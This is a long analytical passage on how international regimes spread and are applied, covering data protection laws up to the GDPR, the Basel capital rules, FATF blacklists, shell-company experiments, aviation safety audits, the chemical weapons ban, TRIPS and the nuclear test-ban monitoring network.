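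Suppose the scheme costs as much per district as 16 prevented cases are worth. On the trial's figures, it looks like a bargain. A statistician might notice that well-run districts were overrepresented and reweight the results to match the country, which lowers the estimate to 18 prevented cases per district. The scheme still looks worthwhile because 18 is more than 16, but reweighting doesn't correct for the effect of the temporary inspectors. Only a second measurement, after the inspectors had left, would show that the scheme loses money.

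The first adopters of an international rule are volunteers, and they are often rich countries with capable administrations. How well their results apply to other states depends on what they are testing. The nuclear inspectors' trials of environmental sampling mostly tested a physical method, and uranium particles behave much the same in any country. A national authority's ability to inspect thousands of companies, answer complaints and resist political interference depends more on the country, so success in Sweden is weak evidence that a rule would work in a country with few trained staff. A group of first adopters could make its results more useful to others by including at least one country where the rule is likely to be hard to apply.

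### Data protection from Hesse to the GDPR

Hesse's law covered only public offices and created a commissioner to supervise them. Sweden's national law also applied to companies. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised file on people needed a permit from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board. The board could manage this while computers were rare, but as they became common, it had to review a great many harmless customer and membership lists. In 1982 Sweden limited the permit requirement to more sensitive files.

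Sweden also required permission to send personal files abroad for processing, and other European countries introduced controls of their own. Governments began to worry that incompatible laws would obstruct international business. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted voluntary guidelines with eight principles. For example, organisations should state why they are collecting data, keep it secure and let people see the data held about them. A year later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened Convention 108 for signature. The convention made similar principles binding on the states that ratified it, and took effect in 1985.

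The principles spread beyond Europe before the European Union had any data protection law. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 and New Zealand's of 1993 both refer to the OECD guidelines. An Australian judge, Michael Kirby, had chaired the expert group that drafted the guidelines. Researchers would expect to find such professional ties if the principles spread by imitation, but Australian officials may equally have studied the principles and found them sensible.

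Within Europe, voluntary adoption left gaps. In 1989 France's data protection authority stopped Fiat from sending employee records from its French offices to Italy, which had no general data protection law, until the Italian parent company promised by contract to protect them. The European Union's 1995 directive addressed this by requiring every member state to pass a law that met common standards and to set up an independent supervisory authority. Personal data could then move freely between members. The directive also prohibited members from sending data to countries outside the Union without "adequate" protection, with some exceptions.

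The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, corrected several weaknesses in the directive. Member states had written the directive into national law in different ways, so the Union replaced it with a regulation that applies directly in all of them. The GDPR also dropped the general duty to notify authorities about data processing, which, according to its preamble, had imposed costs without always improving protection. Sweden had learned something similar about permits in 1982, thirteen years before the directive made notification a general requirement, so even neighbours evidently did not always learn from each other.

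The GDPR's duty to report data breaches, one of its best-known provisions, started in the United States. California passed a law in 2002 that required organisations to tell people when a security breach exposed their data. The European Union introduced a breach reporting duty for telecommunications companies in 2009. The GDPR then extended this duty to organisations in general, which normally have 72 hours to report a serious breach to the authorities.

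### Access to the European market

Europe's restriction on sending personal data abroad gave other governments a commercial reason to adopt similar laws. Companies in countries with the European Commission's approval can receive personal data from Europe without special safeguards. Companies elsewhere usually need additional contracts or must rely on an exception, which is inconvenient for a call centre or payroll firm with European clients. CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes the spread of GDPR-style laws partly to concerns that other countries share with Europe and partly to the wish to keep data flowing.

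These two motives can be seen separately in New Zealand. It wrote its 1993 law before the directive existed, so European approval cannot explain it. European officials later found weaknesses in that law. Some foreigners had no right to see their records, and a company could pass European data through New Zealand to a country with lax rules. New Zealand amended its law on both points in 2010 and received approval in 2012.

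Japan's motive is even clearer. To obtain approval in 2019, it adopted supplementary rules that protected only data arriving from the European Union. If the Japanese government had adopted them because of good results in Europe, it would presumably have applied them to everyone's data. Japan later extended one of these protections, which concerned data that companies keep for less than six months, to all personal data. A rule that a government first accepts to gain market access can therefore become part of its ordinary law.

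This kind of pressure does not require a threat. Simmons and colleagues cite Gruber's idea of "go-it-alone power", in which large countries change the situation for everyone else by acting together. Competition can then spread the rules further. Once one country has European approval, a neighbour that competes for the same outsourcing work has a reason to seek it too.

The United States had enough bargaining power to obtain different terms. In 2000 the European Commission agreed that American companies could receive European data if they volunteered to follow a set of privacy principles, so the United States did not have to pass a general privacy law. The European Union's highest court struck down that arrangement in 2015 and its successor in 2020, and the two sides agreed on a third version in 2023. Access to the European market has probably changed the laws of smaller economies more than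 those of the United States, which sends Europe most of its digital services.

Countries that join the European Union must adopt its laws. Albania, a candidate for membership, replaced its 2008 data protection law in December 2024 with one explicitly aligned with the GDPR. It would therefore be a mistake to count Albania as evidence that countries adopt EU rules to gain market access or because they have learned from the GDPR's results.

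Greenleaf's yearly figures are consistent with a strong European influence but do not prove it. An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first data protection law from 1973 to March 2025, and the average since 2020 is 5.4. The GDPR could explain the increase, but so could the spread of smartphones and online shopping, which gave governments everywhere more personal data to worry about. The total also depends on which laws are counted. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* gives a lower figure for early 2025, probably in part because it counts only comprehensive laws that are already in effect.

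Because so many countries now have data privacy laws, much of the activity has moved to revising existing ones. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) lists 12 countries that gained their first law in 2023 and 2024, but judges for the first time that revisions have become more important than new laws. The later adopters are now going through rounds of revision, as Sweden did in 1982.

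It remains hard to tell whether governments are revising their data protection laws because of results. Data protection has no measure of success comparable to the share of children without health insurance, so governments have no simple way to compare how well different laws work. Shipan and Volden suggest that policymakers may take wide adoption without repeal as a sign of success. This shortcut is unreliable here, because a country that repealed its law would risk losing its European approval even if the law had done nothing for its citizens.

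## Do later adopters apply the rules they take on?

A government adopts an international rule when it passes a law or accepts a treaty. It applies the rule when officials and companies change what they do, and it keeps the rule if those changes last after outside attention has moved elsewhere. Greenleaf's count of 172 data protection laws measures only adoption.

Passing a law without enforcing it is tempting because foreigners can read a law far more easily than they can watch officials at work. A government under pressure can get much of the reward for adopting a rule while sparing powerful domestic companies the cost of complying. In other countries, ministers intend to enforce the rule but cannot pay enough inspectors. Later adopters might be especially prone to both problems, since the states that most wanted a rule, or could most easily carry it out, have often adopted it already. But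 later adopters also start with a finished text and can learn from other countries' mistakes.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, so a bank whose regulator lets it hold less can undercut foreign competitors. In January 1987 the Bank of England and the American banking regulators agreed on a common way to measure capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presents the agreement as a response to demands from international banks. The two countries' *Agreed proposal* (1987) gives its main aim as convergence among countries with major banking centres. London and New York were the most important of these centres, so other governments had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet the joint standard there anyway.

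In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors and central bankers from twelve rich countries, issued the Basel Accord. Its best-known rule, as GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* describes it, is a minimum ratio:

$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}} \geq 8\%$$

Under the Basel Accord, a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company but only $4 for a $100 home mortgage, because mortgages counted at half their value. The Basel Committee wrote the Accord for its own members' international banks and had no power to bind anyone, yet more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

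A country can have this rule in law while its banks are close to failure. Suppose a bank has lent $1,000 million to companies and has $90 million of capital, a ratio of 9 percent, but borrowers will never repay $50 million of the loans. If the supervisor makes the bank admit this loss, its capital falls to $40 million and its loans to $950 million, a ratio of 4.2 percent. If the supervisor lets the bank report the bad loans as sound, its ratio stays at 9 percent, and foreigners would see the correct law and a healthy figure.

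After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, international organisations pressed governments in the region to adopt Western standards for banking supervision, company accounts and corporate governance. Walter's *Governing finance* examined Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand and found varying degrees of "mock" compliance. Real compliance would have been very costly for private companies, many of them family-owned, and politically difficult for governments. The depth of the crisis made compliance harder still, because a supervisor who insisted on honest accounts for bad loans would presumably have had to close or rescue many banks at once. More than a decade after the crisis, Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, still thought that companies and officials in the region generally feigned compliance with international corporate governance standards.

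Many poorer countries later adopted parts of Basel II and Basel III, the Accord's much longer successors. The case studies in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 book edited by Emily Jones, suggest that they often did so to reassure foreign investors and other regulators. Ethiopia, which then kept foreign banks out, largely ignored the new standards. Some governments adopted only the simpler parts, which may be sensible for a country whose banks mostly take deposits and make loans. This selective adoption differs from paper compliance because the regulator may fully apply the parts it chose.

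The countries that wrote the rules have a mixed record too. Walter's *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* describes considerable differences in how countries applied financial standards before the 2008 crisis, and an implicit agreement among the major ones not to look closely at the details. The Basel Committee began to assess its members' rules in 2012. In 2014 it graded the European Union's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the American version "largely compliant". China, India, Mexico and South Africa, which had no part in writing the 1988 Accord and joined the Committee only in 2009, all received the top grade. These grades mainly compare national regulations with the Basel text. They show that some later adopters copied the rules more faithfully than some of those who wrote them, but they cannot rule out that the four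 newcomers complied only on paper.

The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017, and its members were due to apply the final parts from January 2023, a date already pushed back a year because of the pandemic. Canada started that year, Japan in 2024, and Switzerland and the European Union in January 2025. But the European Union has postponed its rules on trading risks to 2027, and Canada has indefinitely suspended increases in the "output floor", which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Britain moved its start date to January 2027. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, but banks fiercely opposed it, and there was still no final rule at the end of 2025. Each delay gave other governments a reason to wait, because no government wants its own banks to face the stricter rule alone.

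### Money laundering and the power of a list

Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime as lawful income. In 1989 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) with the European Commission and eight other countries to combat it. The FATF's 40 Recommendations are soft law, meaning they are not legally binding. Among other things, they require countries to criminalise money laundering and to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF has about 40 members, but nearly every other country belongs to a regional body that has promised to follow the FATF's standards.

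The FATF uses peer review to check whether countries follow its recommendations. Officials from other countries and organisations read a country's laws, visit it and grade it on each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Reviewers originally concentrated on the laws. Since the FATF revised its standards in 2012, they have also assessed results, and the round of reviews that began in late 2025 gives results more weight.

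The FATF's members at first preferred peer pressure and did not try to enforce the Recommendations until 2000. The FATF is now best known for its public lists of countries that fall short. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, note that most observers consider these lists key to its influence. Under the procedure used since 2010, a country with enough failing grades first gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF publishes its name with a list of the problems to fix. Most of these countries go on the "grey list" of those that have promised reforms. The "black list" names those that pose a serious risk, and only Iran and North Korea had faced calls for countermeasures by the early 2020s.

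Listing by the FATF seems to speed up legislation a great deal. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) studied laws that make it a crime to fund terrorists. In a later talk, Morse reported that about 20 countries had strong laws of this kind in 2009 and more than 100 had them about six years later. Listed countries were eight times as likely as unlisted ones to adopt such a law. Nearly all had done so within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over a similar period. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower than many listed countries. The FATF told listed countries exactly which legal gaps to close, so the finding is good evidence about adoption but rather weak evidence about anything else, including whether countries apply the laws.

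According to Morse, foreign banks treat the list as a warning. They delay payments, charge more or end relationships with banks in the listed country, and those banks then lobby their own government for stricter laws. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. Case-Ruchala and Nance question it, and the drop in bank lending seen in a sample of 656 quarterly observations disappears in a fuller sample of 2,680. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used different methods and more detailed data, and found that money flowing into a country falls by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP after the country joins the grey list. Only 40 to 70 percent of the loss is recovered after the country leaves the list. Whichever finding is right, a finance minister who believes that listing will frighten investors has reason to pass the law, even if the belief is exaggerated.

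Fear of the list can also make poor countries spend money on problems they barely have. Al-Jarani's *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* argues that many cannot spare the resources to apply the standards but fear the consequences of refusing. These countries can save money by passing the required laws and doing little to apply them.

### Who will sell an anonymous company?

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman observed conduct directly. A shell company has a legal identity but little or no business of its own. Most are lawful, but if nobody can trace the real owner, a criminal can use one to hold bank accounts and property in secret. The FATF therefore requires that the authorities be able to find the owner, which in practice usually depends on whether the firm that sets up the company checks the customer's identity.

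The researchers posed as 21 invented business consultants and emailed firms that set up companies. Each consultant wanted to limit taxes and legal liability, requested confidentiality and asked which identity documents the firm needed. In 2011 and 2012 the team sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In the ordinary version, the consultant was from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions, which the team assigned at random, hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the FATF's rules or offered extra money for secrecy. The researchers ended each exchange before buying anything.

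In the international sample, 49.3 percent of emails received no reply, compared with 77.3 percent in a separate American sample. Firms that stayed silent because the request looked suspicious would in effect have been following the rule, but suspicion probably explains little of the silence. When the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless question about whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

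Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for the certified proof of identity that the rule requires, and 22 percent asked for no identification. On average, a customer would have to approach 25.2 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. A later paper by members of the team puts the figure for rich countries at about 10, which is still the lowest of the three.

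*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) shows where the groups differed in their results for the ordinary request. Rich countries here are members of the OECD.

| Response, as a share of requests | Tax havens | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 34.8% | 44.7% | 51.1% |
| Offered a company, no photo identification | 4.0% | 13.7% | 8.0% |
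| Asked for an uncertified copy | 15.7% | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| Asked for a certified copy | 39.8% | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Refused | 5.7% | 12.3% | 12.9% |

Tax havens did best. Their firms were the most likely to ask for certified documents and the least likely to ask for nothing. The comparison between rich and developing countries is less clear. Firms in developing countries were less willing than those in rich countries to sell a completely anonymous company, but they were also the least likely to demand a certified copy. It is fair to conclude that rich countries had no general advantage, but not that developing countries applied the whole rule better.

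The United States had done much to spread the rule but was among the worst at applying it. In the American sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied required no identification, and only ten of more than 3,000 requests drew a reply asking for certified documents. Many American states did not license or inspect these firms. Several countries that regulated them had almost perfect records, so firms can follow the rule. American firms reacted to the mention of a domestic enforcer. When the email mentioned the US tax authority, the share of requests that led to an offer with no identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Outside the United States, mentioning the FATF and possible penalties did not clearly change that share.

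Allred and colleagues expected the good results from tax havens because setting up companies is important to the havens' economies and because they have little power to resist a blacklist. A threat to that business is serious for the Cayman Islands, whereas nobody really expected foreign banks to stop dealing with the United States.

They also compared firms' behaviour with the FATF's published grades on three relevant recommendations. Grades on two of them predicted almost nothing about what firms did, and grades on the third explained less than 4 percent of the variation. The reviewers were strict on the recommendation that covers company-formation firms, failing 114 of 162 countries and giving none the top grade. But they were grading laws, which turned out to be a poor guide to how firms behaved.

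*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) uses a different legal index, which tracks 61 countries and territories from 1990 to 2015. This index predicts firms' behaviour somewhat better, explaining about 17 percent of the variation. In 2000 most tax havens still had weaker laws than the large rich economies, but by 2015, after years of outside pressure, most had stricter ones. The havens therefore adopted many of these rules later, and in the 2011–12 experiment their firms were already more careful.

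The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with slightly over 5,400 requests. Offers with no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of requests, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but the results showed no improvement after ten years of new laws. One popular reform, the public register of owners, relied on people to tell the truth, and Britain's register came to include a false entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" with Heaven as his country of residence.

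The United States then showed how easily a powerful state can drop a rule. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

### Aviation safety audits

Governments agreed in 1944 to follow common aviation standards, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes and revises. Each country's regulator licenses that country's pilots and airlines, and for decades other countries mostly accepted its work without checking it.

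In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration began to assess foreign regulators in 1992. Its inspectors check whether a country has the laws, trained staff and procedures to enforce ICAO's standards on its airlines. If the regulator fails, the country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer supervision, but cannot add new ones. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government to improve the regulator.

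ICAO started its own assessments in 1996. They were confidential and took place only when a government asked for one, which left out the countries with the most to hide. In 1998 ICAO's members agreed to compulsory audits for all of them, beginning in January 1999. The audits first covered staff licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, and in 2005 ICAO extended them to almost all of its safety standards. Many governments probably found it easier to accept an international auditor because the United States was already judging them on its own.

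South Korea, which did not yet exist as a state when governments signed the 1944 convention, recovered quickly from a downgrade. The United States downgraded its regulator in August 2001 and restored its top rating that December, after rapid reforms. In a 2008 ICAO audit, South Korea scored over 98 percent, among the highest results in the world. Thailand took much longer. ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern there in 2015, and the United States downgraded it the same year. Thailand reorganised its regulator, hired British experts and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the top rating until April 2025.

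A country's ICAO score is the share of several hundred audit questions on which its answers and evidence satisfy the auditors. The world average was roughly 70 percent in the mid-2020s, with some countries above 95 percent and others below 30. Even after 25 years of compulsory audits, a typical country falls well short in its written rules, staffing or practice. Many countries struggle to recruit and keep qualified inspectors, because airlines can usually pay them more.

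It is hard to tell how much the audits improve safety. Countries with low scores tend to have more accidents per flight, but they also tend to have less money, older aircraft and poorer airports. Accidents are also too rare to judge one country by. At a rate of two accidents per million flights, a country with 50,000 flights a year would expect

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ accidents a year}$$

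or one a decade. Even if an audit halved the risk, the difference could take several decades to show. A high score can also miss a local danger. In December 2024 a Jeju Air plane overran a runway at Muan in South Korea and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 people.

Still, the aviation audits have an advantage over the FATF's early reviews because a country needs more than a well-written law to score well. Auditors ask for inspection records and visit the people who are supposed to have made them.

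### Is late adoption the problem?

The three regimes put very different pressures on the states that adopted their rules.

| | Bank capital | Company ownership | Aviation oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shaped the rule | Supervisors from twelve rich countries | A small group, mostly rich | Nearly all states, through ICAO |
| Who paid for capacity | Banks and national supervisors, with some foreign advice | Governments and private firms | Governments and airlines, with some foreign aid |
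| Who checked | At first hardly anyone; later the IMF, the World Bank and the Basel Committee | Peer reviewers, who mostly read laws until about 2013 | American inspectors, then ICAO auditors |
| What refusal cost | Investors' confidence, sometimes an IMF loan | A place on a public list | New routes to the United States |

Helping to write the rules did not guarantee that a country would apply them. American regulators helped create both the Basel Accord and the FATF, yet the United States has been slow to apply Basel III and was among the easiest places to buy an anonymous company. Wealth did not guarantee compliance either, since rich countries could easily have afforded to inspect the firms that sell companies.

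What countries lose by refusing and how their compliance is checked seem to matter more, particularly in combination. Listing had a strong effect on terrorist-financing laws because reviewers could read the laws and the FATF named the countries without them. Listing and the grades had less effect on conduct that reviewers rarely saw. In East Asia, bank supervisors faced strong foreign pressure to change, but the banks and companies they supervised stood to lose from the change. In aviation, a failed assessment hurts the airlines, so they have a reason to want inspectors who can pass the next one.

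Late adoption alone is a poor predictor of weak application. Tax havens tightened many of their laws later than rich countries did, but applied the identity rule better. South Korea was late to join both the financial and aviation regimes. Walter's study of finance lists it among the states that complied only on paper, yet its aviation scores are near the top. The number of states that have accepted the Additional Protocol for nuclear inspections is also a poor measure of application, because a state can accept it before it has shown that it has no undeclared material.

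Late adopters that are also poor often apply rules badly, as low aviation scores and the lack of certified identity checks in developing countries suggest. Their lateness may only reflect a shortage of money and trained staff. None of these studies compares early and late adopters with similar wealth, staffing and exposure to penalties, so a small separate effect of lateness remains possible. If the main obstacle is a shortage of inspectors, late adopters will still need funding to hire more, even after an extra decade of watching the first adopters.

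## What became of regimes adopted whole?

In the 1990s, governments concluded four agreements that set out their main duties from the start: bans on chemical weapons, nuclear tests and anti-personnel mines, and a code of intellectual property rules. De Búrca and colleagues found that comprehensive regimes mostly appeared in two periods, one of them just after the Cold War, when these four were concluded. Governments wrote the agreements at very different speeds and tested some of their procedures thoroughly and others not at all. Reluctant states had more freedom to refuse some of the agreements than others.

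### Chemical weapons

In 1974 Japan proposed banning chemical weapons in stages, through a treaty that would exempt some chemicals at first and cover more of them as inspection methods improved. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide that the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) produced while talks were still under way, describes how this idea faded. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a full ban in bilateral talks between 1976 and 1980.

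The choice may have caused years of delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993, and during the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds. But a partial ban might not have stopped Iraq, which was already violating a 1925 treaty against using such weapons in war.

Inspection was one of the hardest questions. In 1984 the United States proposed letting members demand inspections of one another's government sites at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union and its allies were very critical of the idea until they changed their position in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how a government could admit foreign inspectors to a weapons depot or a company's laboratory without giving away unrelated secrets.

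In 1988 they decided to try it. Many countries from every political bloc held trial inspections at their own facilities and compared the results in 1989. Britain also rehearsed "challenge inspections", short-notice visits to any place another member suspects. It had completed six at government sites by late 1990, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. The inspectors could visit a random selection of places rather than all of them. IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, reported that four trials at military sites had convinced Britain that inspectors could do useful work even where it stored nuclear weapons, without learning its secrets. The final treaty allows this kind of "managed access".

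The United States and the Soviet Union had the two largest stocks of chemical weapons. Under a 1989 memorandum, they exchanged data and carried out their own verification experiments to help the wider talks, according to the American government document *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

These trials answered a real objection, but their conditions were fairly easy. Governments were mostly inspecting themselves, and Tucker (2002) notes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the trial teams had only about ten people, far fewer than a large site might need. Real inspections began in 1997. During an early one in the United States, the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their American escorts would neither lend them the right one nor let them buy it, because it would not be officially approved equipment. Smithson tells this story in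 *Still Rudderless* as part of a long complaint about American conduct. In 1998 Congress passed a law allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the United States had originally proposed that nobody be able to refuse one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 with nearly 200 pages of rules, including annexes. Members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members from 2000, so staying out became more costly over time. American chemical companies stood to lose foreign customers, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so five days before it came into force.

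Detailed rules did not ensure prompt compliance. By March 1999 inspectors had made about 430 routine visits, but only 91 of the 121 members had submitted any of the required declarations, according to UNIDIR's *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999). The United States had not yet declared its chemical industry.

Even so, the Convention has achieved a great deal. Members have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of weapons they declared. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023, which completed the work eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed. The OPCW (2023), which runs the inspections, counted 193 members and only four countries outside the Convention.

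Syria is the worst failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid other weapons and went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. They restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government let inspectors into previously undeclared sites, where they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. AP (2026) reports both decisions. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first declared chemical weapons that Syria had destroyed under their supervision since 2014.

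Much of the old programme remains unexplained. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 19 unresolved problems with Syria's declarations and more than 100 places that may have been involved. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, but the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Pressure had brought Syria into the treaty and removed a large stockpile, but a full accounting was not possible until Syria had a government willing to provide one.

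Members have also used chemical weapons elsewhere, or been accused of it. OPCW experts found CS, a riot control agent that the treaty forbids in warfare, in battlefield samples from Ukraine. In February 2026 five European governments concluded from samples of the remains of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a lethal toxin. There are also allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, but OPCW staff cannot investigate them on their own initiative.

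Any member could request a challenge inspection, but none had by 2002, and none is publicly known to have done so since. A government that makes a request risks exposing its intelligence sources and provoking a request against itself. The part of the treaty that Britain rehearsed most carefully has therefore never been tested in practice. Members have been more willing to vote against Russia, which lost its seat on the governing council in 2023 by a single vote. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, while Estonia, the lower-placed of the two winners, received 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

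### Patents as the price of trade

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is the clearest case of rich countries pressing a full set of rules on reluctant ones. It was part of the 1994 package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and it sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets. Members must offer patents lasting at least 20 years from the application date in all fields of technology, including medicines. When negotiations began in 1986, dozens of countries did not allow patents on medicines, which let local companies sell cheap copies.

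Rich countries had used similar rules at home for years, but nobody had tried the package in poor countries to see how it would affect drug prices. A smaller first step was available, since India and other developing countries wanted to limit the talks largely to trade in counterfeit goods. The United States wanted much more, and in 1988 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian products because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines.

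In return, developing countries also received promises from rich countries to reduce farm subsidies and to phase out quotas on imported textiles and clothing over ten years. A country that wanted these benefits had to accept TRIPS too, because the WTO agreements came as a single package. The United States and the European Community also planned to leave the old trade treaty, so a country that refused would have lost its guaranteed terms of access to their markets.

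The timing of the bargain favoured rich countries. Importers had to bring 16 percent of their textile and clothing trade under normal rules in 1995, another 17 percent in 1998 and 18 percent in 2002. This left 49 percent until the last day of the phase-out, in January 2005. By then, most developing countries had been bound by the main TRIPS standards for five years.

TRIPS gave poorer countries more time, and members later extended the deadlines for the very poorest, which the United Nations calls least developed countries.

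| Countries and rules | Original deadline | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | January 1996 | Unchanged |
| Developing countries, most rules | January 2000 | Unchanged |
| Developing countries, product patents in fields they had not covered | January 2005 | Unchanged |
| Least developed countries, most rules | January 2006 | July 2034, after extensions in 2005, 2013 and 2021 |
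| Least developed countries, medicine patents | January 2006 | January 2033, after extensions in 2002 and 2015 |

The delay for the poorest countries, originally eleven years, will thus last almost forty. A country loses this exemption when it leaves the least developed group, which worries Bangladesh because its large drug industry grew partly under it. Some countries never made full use of the extra time. Several poor French-speaking African states, for example, adopted medicine patents early through a regional agreement.

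The delays had a large effect on drug prices. Because India did not have to grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, the Indian company Cipla could offer a combination of HIV drugs in 2001 for $350 per patient a year, while the patented versions cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. A trial before 1994 could have produced this kind of information about prices, but trade negotiators got it during an epidemic, after 39 drug companies had sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper.

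In November 2001, at Doha, WTO members declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. They also identified a gap in the rules on compulsory licences, which allow a company to make a patented product without the owner's permission. TRIPS required production under such a licence to be mainly for the domestic market. If a Canadian company made 10 million tablets under a compulsory licence, it could export fewer than half of them. A country with no drug factories could issue its own licence, but no company there could make the drugs.

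A 2003 waiver let countries make medicines under licence entirely for export to countries that could not produce them. WTO members agreed in 2005 to turn the waiver into an amendment, which took effect in January 2017 after two-thirds of them had accepted it. Very few countries have used the procedure. Canada's Apotex shipped HIV medicine to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009, but only after years of preparation and separate notifications by the two governments. The amendment closed the legal gap, but it did not make export licences practical. Supporters argue that the possibility of a licence can push prices down, which is plausible but difficult to measure.

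The same dispute returned during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending several kinds of intellectual property protection for vaccines, tests and treatments. Members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower waiver that covers only vaccine patents and lasts five years. By then, vaccine supply was no longer the main problem in most places. Members later failed to agree on extending the waiver to tests and treatments.

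TRIPS remains in force, and most of its original standards are intact. Enforcement has been weaker since the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, although some members have agreed to use arbitration instead. In July 2025 arbitrators upheld a European complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Members have stayed in TRIPS mainly because leaving it would mean leaving the WTO, so their continued membership does not show that they like the patent rules.

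### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its technical preparation was even more thorough than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 1976 governments set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could jointly detect explosions. The group held its 28th session in 1989, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1989), where states later negotiated the treaty. The scientists organised international trials in 1984 and 1991, in which stations exchanged seismic data for several weeks. A third trial began in January 1995 and was running while diplomats wrote the text.

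The treaty's monitoring network grew out of this work. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine-tenths of them are operating. Some stations measure vibrations in the ground, some detect sound in the ocean or the atmosphere, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. More than 20 seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, though the explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tons of TNT. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon gas consistent with the test.

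*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a government wanting a 90 percent chance of evading the seismic network would have to keep an underground explosion below the equivalent of 100 tons of TNT. Even the smallest American tests in the years before the treaty were typically much larger.

But the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by all 44 listed states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted this rule so that they would not have to give up testing while potential nuclear rivals stayed free to test. India objected to being on the list and blocked agreement in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

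This entry rule would have been risky even with a much friendlier list. Suppose each of the 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would ratify is

$$0.95^{44} \approx 0.10$$

or about one in ten. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and the mine treaty 40, but from any states. The test-ban treaty had passed both totals within about five years, and by 2025 it had 178 ratifications. Nine states on the list were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed without having a ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed.

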